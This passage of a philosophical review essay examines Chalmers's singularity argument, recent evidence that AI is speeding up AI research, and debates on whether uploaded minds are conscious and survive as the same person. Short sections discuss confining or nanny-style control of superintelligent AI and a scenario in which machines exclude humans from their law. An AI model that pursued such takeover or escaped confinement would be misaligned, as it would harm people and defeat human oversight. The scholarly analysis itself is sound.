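These reasons are stronger against some forecasts than against Chalmers's. Thorstad mainly argues against growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, as in Nick Bostrom's model, in which intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18. A hundredfold increase over thirty years requires growth of only about 17% a year. The evidence from games also depends on the scale used to measure skill. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The transistor example supports both sides. Research became much less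 productive, but the doubling continued for four decades because the industry put in far more researchers and money. If AI systems do the research, each advance can add to the supply of researchers, so the outcome depends on whether that supply grows faster than the problems get harder.

### Evidence from AI research

Economists have turned this into a measurable condition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They infer from past data that 1% more research effort makes AI algorithms about 1% more efficient, and that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score. The loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise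 research effort by at least another 1%, or about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops both models, reported that AI made them about four times as productive, up from roughly no gain then. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high. They also think the return has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

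This is close to a test of the proportionality thesis. At the threshold, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, as in Chalmers's 10% case, and below it growth slows, as in the square-root case. On these figures, the thesis fails for software that improves itself on a fixed stock of computers. But Chalmers doesn't assume fixed hardware. More capable AI brings in money for more chips and may help design them.

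Researchers disagree about whether research can advance faster than the supply of computers grows. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an intelligence explosion fizzles out if thinking and computing power for experiments are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu's test of whether the two are complements was inconclusive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews studies of software research and finds that the returns may be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth, though this evidence is also inconclusive.

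More direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

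METR's finding makes it hard to believe that returns have already collapsed. AI is now helping to make better AI, as Good expected, and progress is getting faster. METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But the finding doesn't establish the proportionality thesis, which is about what a designer can do because it is more intelligent, since Anthropic still had human researchers and a growing supply of computers. A year also covers only a few generations of models, and Chalmers needs dozens, each with a 10% gain, so Thorstad's complaint about generalising from Turing applies here too.

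Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the assessment, roughly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers had to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her guess to about ten. If she is right, labour must keep speeding up just to hold the new pace. Cotra nonetheless thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, since better models would speed up researchers even more.

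The restriction to well-specified tasks raises another doubt. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI rapidly gets better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, where answers are easy to check, but not at work that needs judgement or taste. Chalmers would call this a correlation obstacle, because there would be an explosion in G, the self-amplifying ability, without much of one in H, the ability people care about.

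### Defeaters and steering

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, defeaters may stop the process. In 2010 Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, including the motives of AI+ systems, which might see no advantage in creating their own successors. He was unsure that active prevention could last. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not block the research, because a foreign power would then develop the technology first.

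Recent events show both a motive to slow AI development and the difficulty of doing so. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. At the time, METR was measuring how much his own company had sped up. Local opposition has had more tangible results. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Enough opposition of this kind would turn a motivational defeater into a shortage of resources.

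The philosopher Jesse Prinz expects a more exotic defeater, based on Bostrom's simulation argument. According to that argument, if advanced civilisations run many simulated worlds, simulated people greatly outnumber everyone else, and we are probably simulated too. Our creators would be superintelligent, and Prinz thinks they would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and threatened them. Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but doubts that the simulators would bother to destroy us. They might run millions of universes at once, as scientists leave programs running overnight, and look only at the statistics. A simulation that nobody watches has little opportunity to affect its creators, who could also take precautions against leaks. This reply makes our destruction less predictable, but it relies on a guess about how superintelligent scientists behave. Chalmers's safer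 reply is that his conclusion is only about what happens absent defeaters, so it survives even if Prinz is right. Prinz's scenario also includes superintelligence already, in the simulators.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would monitor the world and prevent anyone from building more AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers objects that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time it is ready, somebody will probably have built an ordinary AI one level more intelligent, making the nanny obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but one breakaway group could still ruin it. The objection is persuasive while developers compete. If they could cooperate well enough to build the nanny first, they could probably also agree to delay building AI+, and would then have less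 need of a nanny.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would confine AI+ and never release it, even with good evidence that it is benign. Chalmers is not sure he agrees, because somebody will probably build an unconfined AI+ eventually, and he would prefer the first one to be benign.

Hanson likens conflict between humans and machines to conflict between generations. As younger people gain power, older people use law and contract to keep their position, paying the young to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers replies that the power gap between AI+ and humans would be far larger than the gap between young and old. Humans might have too little to pay with, and AI+ might have little reason to respect human law. Hanson could say that machines would want a stable legal system for dealing with one another, and would be reluctant to damage it by robbing humans. But machines could keep the law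 among themselves and exclude humans from it, as Chalmers suggests invading societies have done to indigenous ones. He concludes that Hanson's approach would still depend on giving the machines suitable values.

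## Consciousness, uploading and personal identity

In the target article, Chalmers expected that people could match the speed and capacity of superintelligent machines in the long run only by giving up their biological brains. He therefore asked whether a person could survive uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, slice it, record its neurons and connections layer by layer, and run a simulation from the record. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would attach to neurons, learn to imitate them and replace them one at a time. Nondestructive uploading would copy the brain and leave it intact. Even if all this is technically possible, an upload might not be conscious, or it might be conscious but a different person from the original.

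### Would an upload be conscious?

Biological theorists of consciousness think only living things can be conscious, while functionalists think the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either, so he doesn't think the mystery favours neurons.

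In Chalmers's main argument, surgeons replace your neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. You behave as before and still say that you are conscious. If the silicon brain has no experiences, yours must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually. If they disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or a piece of one, took you from full experience to none. If they faded gradually, you passed through stages at which you saw, say, only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout. He calls it an "organizational invariant", meaning that systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences. He thinks that simulating a conscious system would produce consciousness, just as a simulated computer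 is a computer, whereas a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

This argument is persuasive but not a proof. A biological theorist can accept that experience would fade during the replacement while the silicon kept the person's reports going. No behavioural test could refute this, since the behaviour is the same by stipulation. But the theorist must then admit that someone who reasons normally could be badly wrong about their own present experience. Chalmers also predicts that people with partly uploaded friends will stop doubting that those friends are conscious. He is probably right, but their belief would not show that the friends are conscious.

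Dennett likes the replacement argument and wonders why it doesn't make Chalmers a thorough materialist like himself. Dennett's position, which Chalmers calls type-A materialism, is that someone who knew all the physical facts about a brain would have nothing left to learn about its experiences. Chalmers disagrees, citing Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary, who knows everything physical about colour but lives in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red. He replies to Dennett that fading consciousness is strange but not logically impossible. Even if it were impossible, the argument would show only that silicon and neurons are on a par. If the physical facts about neurons leave experience unexplained, so do the physical facts about silicon. The argument therefore leads to type-A materialism only if one already assumes it.

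That answer is right, because a comparison between two materials cannot explain how either of them produces experience. Chalmers adds that Kurzweil shares his views that there is a hard problem of consciousness and that machines that seem conscious will almost certainly be conscious. Kurzweil's agreement is little evidence that both views are true, but it weakens Dennett's suggestion that Chalmers rejects type-A materialism for personal reasons. The seven reasons Dennett lists, including faith, fame and Freud, don't explain why Kurzweil agrees. Chalmers is less convincing when he says that Dennett's arguments presuppose their conclusion. He supports this only by referring to an exchange from the 1990s, and Dennett could make the same complaint about the Mary thought experiment.

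Chalmers argued in 1990 that creatures in a simulated world would become dualists if their simulated minds ran separately from the simulated physics. Richard Brown replies that they would do so even if they were zombies, which behave as we do but experience nothing. Chalmers grants that such a dualism need not involve consciousness. Brown also claims that if only biological brains are conscious, a perfect simulation of a person would be a physical duplicate without consciousness. Chalmers answers that it would not be a physical duplicate, because a simulated brain is made of silicon and duplicates only how the original functions.

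### BioDave, DigiDave and the hundred months

A conscious upload could still be a different person. An exact twin might have all your conscious states, but if somebody killed you, you would not live on as the twin. The same organisation is therefore not enough to make someone the same person. In 2010 Chalmers gave one argument that a person would not survive destructive uploading and one that they would.

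Suppose technicians upload Dave and leave his brain intact. There are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, the upload. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's friends and possessions, while DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while the brain survives, destroying the brain can hardly make him Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and leave a copy.

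One reply is that Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely, which is DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. Whether Dave survives would then depend on what happens to somebody else, which many find unacceptable. Chalmers prefers a reply based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's treatment of fission, in which one person splits into two. If surgeons put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, neither of the resulting people is identical to the original, since they aren't identical to each other. Parfit thought that the relation that matters in survival still holds between the original and each of them. It would be unclear whether BioDave or DigiDave owned Dave's house, but Dave could survive in this sense as both.

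An article published by Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with uploading, questions why BioDave's opinion that the procedure failed should outrank DigiDave's opinion that it worked. The question is fair because both remember being Dave. BioDave has the better claim only if personal identity depends on keeping the same body or brain, which is the point in dispute.

In the argument for survival, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon that does the same job. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month. If he is the same person after each replacement as before it, he is the same person after a hundred months, when nothing biological is left of his brain. If 1% seems too much, the surgeons can replace one neuron at a time. If losing one neuron could end a person, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us without our noticing.

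Chalmers then speeds the process up from months to hours, minutes and seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. He sees no obvious point along the way at which Dave stops surviving. This part of the argument is weaker because, as he admits, the intermediate stages may be essential. They seem to be essential for the ship of Theseus. If the crew replaces a ship's planks over the years, it is still the same ship, but one built from scratch to the same plan is arguably a new ship.

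In 2010 Chalmers was "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He leaned towards thinking the same of destructive uploading, but would have hesitated before undergoing it. Philosophers were divided about teletransportation, which destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives it, and 31% thought that the person dies.

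### Jumping and splitting

Schneider and Corabi (2012), in *Metaphysics of Uploading*, doubt that anyone could survive an upload. They argue that a person who survived destructive uploading might be in Australia one moment and in the United States the next without passing through the places in between, and that objects do not move like that.

Chalmers offers Yale University as a counterexample. As he tells it, Yale moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713 (the usual date is 1716), and he imagines that a decree moved it instantly. A university could also exist in two places, or nowhere, for a while. He adds that people can move a database by copying it and deleting the original. If Schneider and Corabi say that people are more fundamental than universities, they contradict the materialism under which they say their argument works.

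These examples refute the claim that no object can jump, but they give little support to the idea that Dave can. A university can be moved by decree because its location is partly a matter of what people agree to recognise, and a database is information, which can be in several places at once. A materialist may think that a person is more like a table, which also isn't fundamental but cannot jump, and Chalmers gives no example of an object of that kind jumping.

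Schneider and Corabi base their objection to gradual uploading on a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the new system comes into being. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment, because the system is 99% biological, then 98%, and so on, and it works throughout. Schneider and Corabi also argue that if gradual uploading preserved the continuity of consciousness, technicians could gradually upload one person to two places, and both results would be continuous with the original. Chalmers doubts that this is easy to arrange. A backup copy that doesn't affect the brain is not part of the continuing system, and two copies that both affect the brain would form one system with it. If the two copies eventually separated, the case would be ordinary fission, like slowly dividing the brain of someone who remains conscious.

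In 2014, Schneider and Corabi still maintained that gradual uploading raises the same problems as instant uploading. Chalmers has the better argument about gradual uploading. The mere possibility of a second continuer cannot show that the only actual continuer is a different person from the original. If it could, nobody would survive a night's sleep, since a surgeon could in principle have divided their brain during it. Schneider and Corabi's objection to instant uploading is stronger, and the Yale example doesn't answer it. Chalmers himself was unsure whether anyone would survive instant uploading.

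### Dainton and the stream of consciousness

To make the best case for gradual uploading, Chalmers had supposed that Dave stays conscious throughout. A single stream of consciousness then runs from the biological brain to the silicon one, which Chalmers took as a very strong reason to say that Dave survives. The philosopher Barry Dainton objects that this reasoning fits badly with both of the general views of survival that attract Chalmers.

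On the further-fact view, someone could know all the physical facts, and all the facts about people's mental states at each moment, and still not know who had survived. On the deflationary view, there is no such deep fact, only various physical and psychological relations between earlier and later selves. Dainton objects that if an unbroken stream of consciousness guarantees survival, no further fact is needed to settle who survives, and there is nothing to deflate.

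In the reply, Chalmers retreats from a view he found plausible in 2010, that no question about survival remains open once we know the stream of consciousness is continuous. He now says the matter is not "cut and dried". Continuity may be the best guide to survival without being infallible, since perhaps one nonphysical self could replace another mid-stream without any break in experience. A deflationist, who thinks there are no deep facts about survival, can still say that continuity is what we care about most.

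Sleep is a difficulty for Dainton because it interrupts the stream of consciousness. He counts the states before and after sleep as continuous if they would have belonged to one stream had the sleeper stayed conscious. Chalmers doubts that this guarantees survival, since one subject might last through an unbroken stream while an interrupted stream contained two subjects. He admits that he may be wrong and that Dainton has thought about it more. Wiley, in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, denies that identity requires a continuous stream. He points to medical cases that should destroy the stream, although people still treat the patient as the same person. This doesn't damage the case for gradual uploading, because Chalmers needs continuity only to be sufficient for survival, not necessary.

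The retreat weakens that case only slightly. If an unbroken stream of consciousness can mislead us, Dave might die during gradual uploading without anything in his experience revealing it, but the same could happen to anyone during an ordinary afternoon. The disagreement matters more for destructive uploading. Dainton thinks it ends the person because it lacks even a potential for continuous consciousness. Chalmers finds it conceivable that someone survives it, and says that if there are further facts, they may be hard to discover through philosophy and science.

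### How Chalmers's view of survival moved

Chalmers uses "Edenic survival" to mean survival as we intuitively picture it, a deep and primitive fact about the self, of the kind we might have enjoyed in the Garden of Eden. In 2010 he did not know whether Edenic survival exists. He was sure that there are further facts about consciousness, because we are certain that we are conscious, but he thought we have no such certainty about Edenic survival. He said that without it, life would still have value, and several relations would still connect us to our later selves, each giving us some reason to care about those selves.

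By 2012 Chalmers had become "a little skeptical" about Edenic survival and doubted the consolation he had offered. He now suggests that people care about keeping the same brain or memories because they take these to be signs of Edenic survival. Once they stop believing in it, the signs no longer give them much reason to care. He therefore leans towards an extreme deflationary view that he finds in psychologist Susan Blackmore's commentary. On this view, our special concern for our own future is irrational or, at best, arational (neither supported nor opposed by reasons). Blackmore allows other reasons to care about later selves. We may want somebody to finish our projects, and everyone may be better off if people look after their future selves. Chalmers says he still finds identity-based concern impossible to abandon.

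His position had different consequences for uploading at each stage.

| View of survival | Gradual uploading | Instant destructive uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Further-fact view (2010) | Plausibly enough for survival | Unclear |
| Moderate deflationary view (2010) | Close to as good as ordinary survival | Reasonably close to as good |
| Extreme deflationary view (2012) | On a par with ordinary survival, if we care about the upload as much | The same |

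On the extreme view, someone who fears that destructive uploading is death and someone who expects to wake up in the computer do not disagree about any deep fact. They care about different things, and neither is mistaken. It is hard to see why someone certain of this view would consider gradual uploading "safer". Chalmers is not quite certain of it, so his preference for gradual uploading makes sense. Gradual uploading protects him if there is Edenic survival and makes little difference if there isn't.

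Chalmers's argument for the extreme view is in tension with his reply to Dainton a page later. Dainton had also objected to Chalmers's claim that tables and chairs would be real even if our universe were a simulation, because a computation need not be laid out in anything like space. Chalmers answers that physics gives us reason to doubt that there is Edenic space anyway. When we give up Edenic colour or space, we use "colour" or "space" for whatever plays the same role. We could treat survival the same way, and say that whatever connects us to our later selves is survival and deserves the usual concern. Chalmers could reply that the role of survival is to justify concern, and that only Edenic survival can do so. But a moderate like Parfit denies this second claim, so the step from the moderate to the extreme view still needs an argument.

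*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) reprints the uploading sections of the target article without the discussion of further facts and deflation. It still calls gradual uploading "certainly the safest method" and includes none of the 2012 argument, so its readers would not know that Chalmers's view had changed.

### Is gradual uploading really different?

Later writers have mostly argued about the step from gradual to instant uploading. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that Chalmers's argument is unsound because gradual uploading isn't uploading. Uploading transmits information, as faxing does, and a fax leaves the original sheet of paper where it was. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit doesn't fax it. Likewise, replacing Dave's neurons inside his skull transmits nothing, so his survival is no evidence about whether he could survive transmission. Goldwater thinks a mind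 could survive transmission only if it were an abstract thing like a novel, which any good copy preserves, and not a particular thing like a painting. There could then be many instances of Dave, just as there are many copies of a book.

In *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, Brenner (2024) considers whether an uploaded person would be a pattern, an immaterial soul, or a computer or part of a computer, among other possibilities. Chalmers leaves this question open, but Goldwater's argument makes it hard to avoid.

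As Weber points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, part of Goldwater's complaint is about words. Chalmers tried to get from one procedure to the other by speeding up the replacement, and did not infer that they are alike from their shared name. But Goldwater has found a gap in this argument, because however fast the surgeons work, they end up with a silicon brain in Dave's head, whereas DigiDave may be in a computer across the room. Chalmers could fill part of the gap with a version of gradual uploading he mentions in passing, in which devices in the brain send each neuron's work to an outside computer by radio. By the end, all of Dave's thinking takes place outside his head, although nobody copied him all at once.

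Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two procedures must either both preserve the person or both fail. They imagine that both produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. The scanned copy may be metres away from the original, but replacing a neuron in place also moves its function by ten to a hundred microns, since two objects cannot occupy the same spot. If distance mattered, there would have to be a distance at which survival suddenly fails, or a range over which the person only partly survives, and Wiley and Koene find both absurd. They make the same argument about speed, adding that "gradual" replacement is faster than it sounds, since finishing in a hundred days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second.

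Gradual and instant replacement may produce identical end products, but this proves less than Wiley and Koene suggest. A perfect forgery may match a painting atom for atom and still be a forgery, because it has a different history. Their argument about distance and speed is harder to answer, and Weber takes up the part about speed. He thinks identity depends on how far an object's own earlier parts cause its later states, which philosophers call immanent causation. In gradual replacement, each silicon neuron has time to become part of the working brain before the next ones arrive, so one brain slowly changes its material. In instant replacement, the old brain does nothing to run the new one, so there are two brains.

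Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become integrated. If someone replaces one part per unit, 97 parts are integrated at any moment. If they replace ten per unit, 70 are, and if they replace everything at once, none are. This gives some substance to the reply that Chalmers had considered the pessimist's best, that the intermediate stages are essential. Weber's argument also assumes that to survive, a person needs a continuing brain, or something that grew out of one, and not just continuing memories and character. Many philosophers accept this assumption, but those who think any reliable cause of the right memories is enough have no reason to accept it.

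Even on Weber's terms, a gradual upload could be very quick. By Wiley and Koene's figures, a one-day upload would require replacing a million neurons every second. If each neuron took a minute to become integrated, only 60 million would still be integrating at any moment, less than a tenth of one percent of the brain. A one-day upload would then be nearly as good as one that took years, and Weber's distinction would count only against procedures lasting minutes or less.

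Weber accepts that there must be either a sharp cut-off among these faster procedures or a range in which it is indeterminate whether the person survives. He says we already accept something similar about ships and trees, but concedes that it is much harder to accept about oneself. This difficulty disappears on the extreme view Chalmers came to favour, because there is no deep fact about survival that could be indeterminate.
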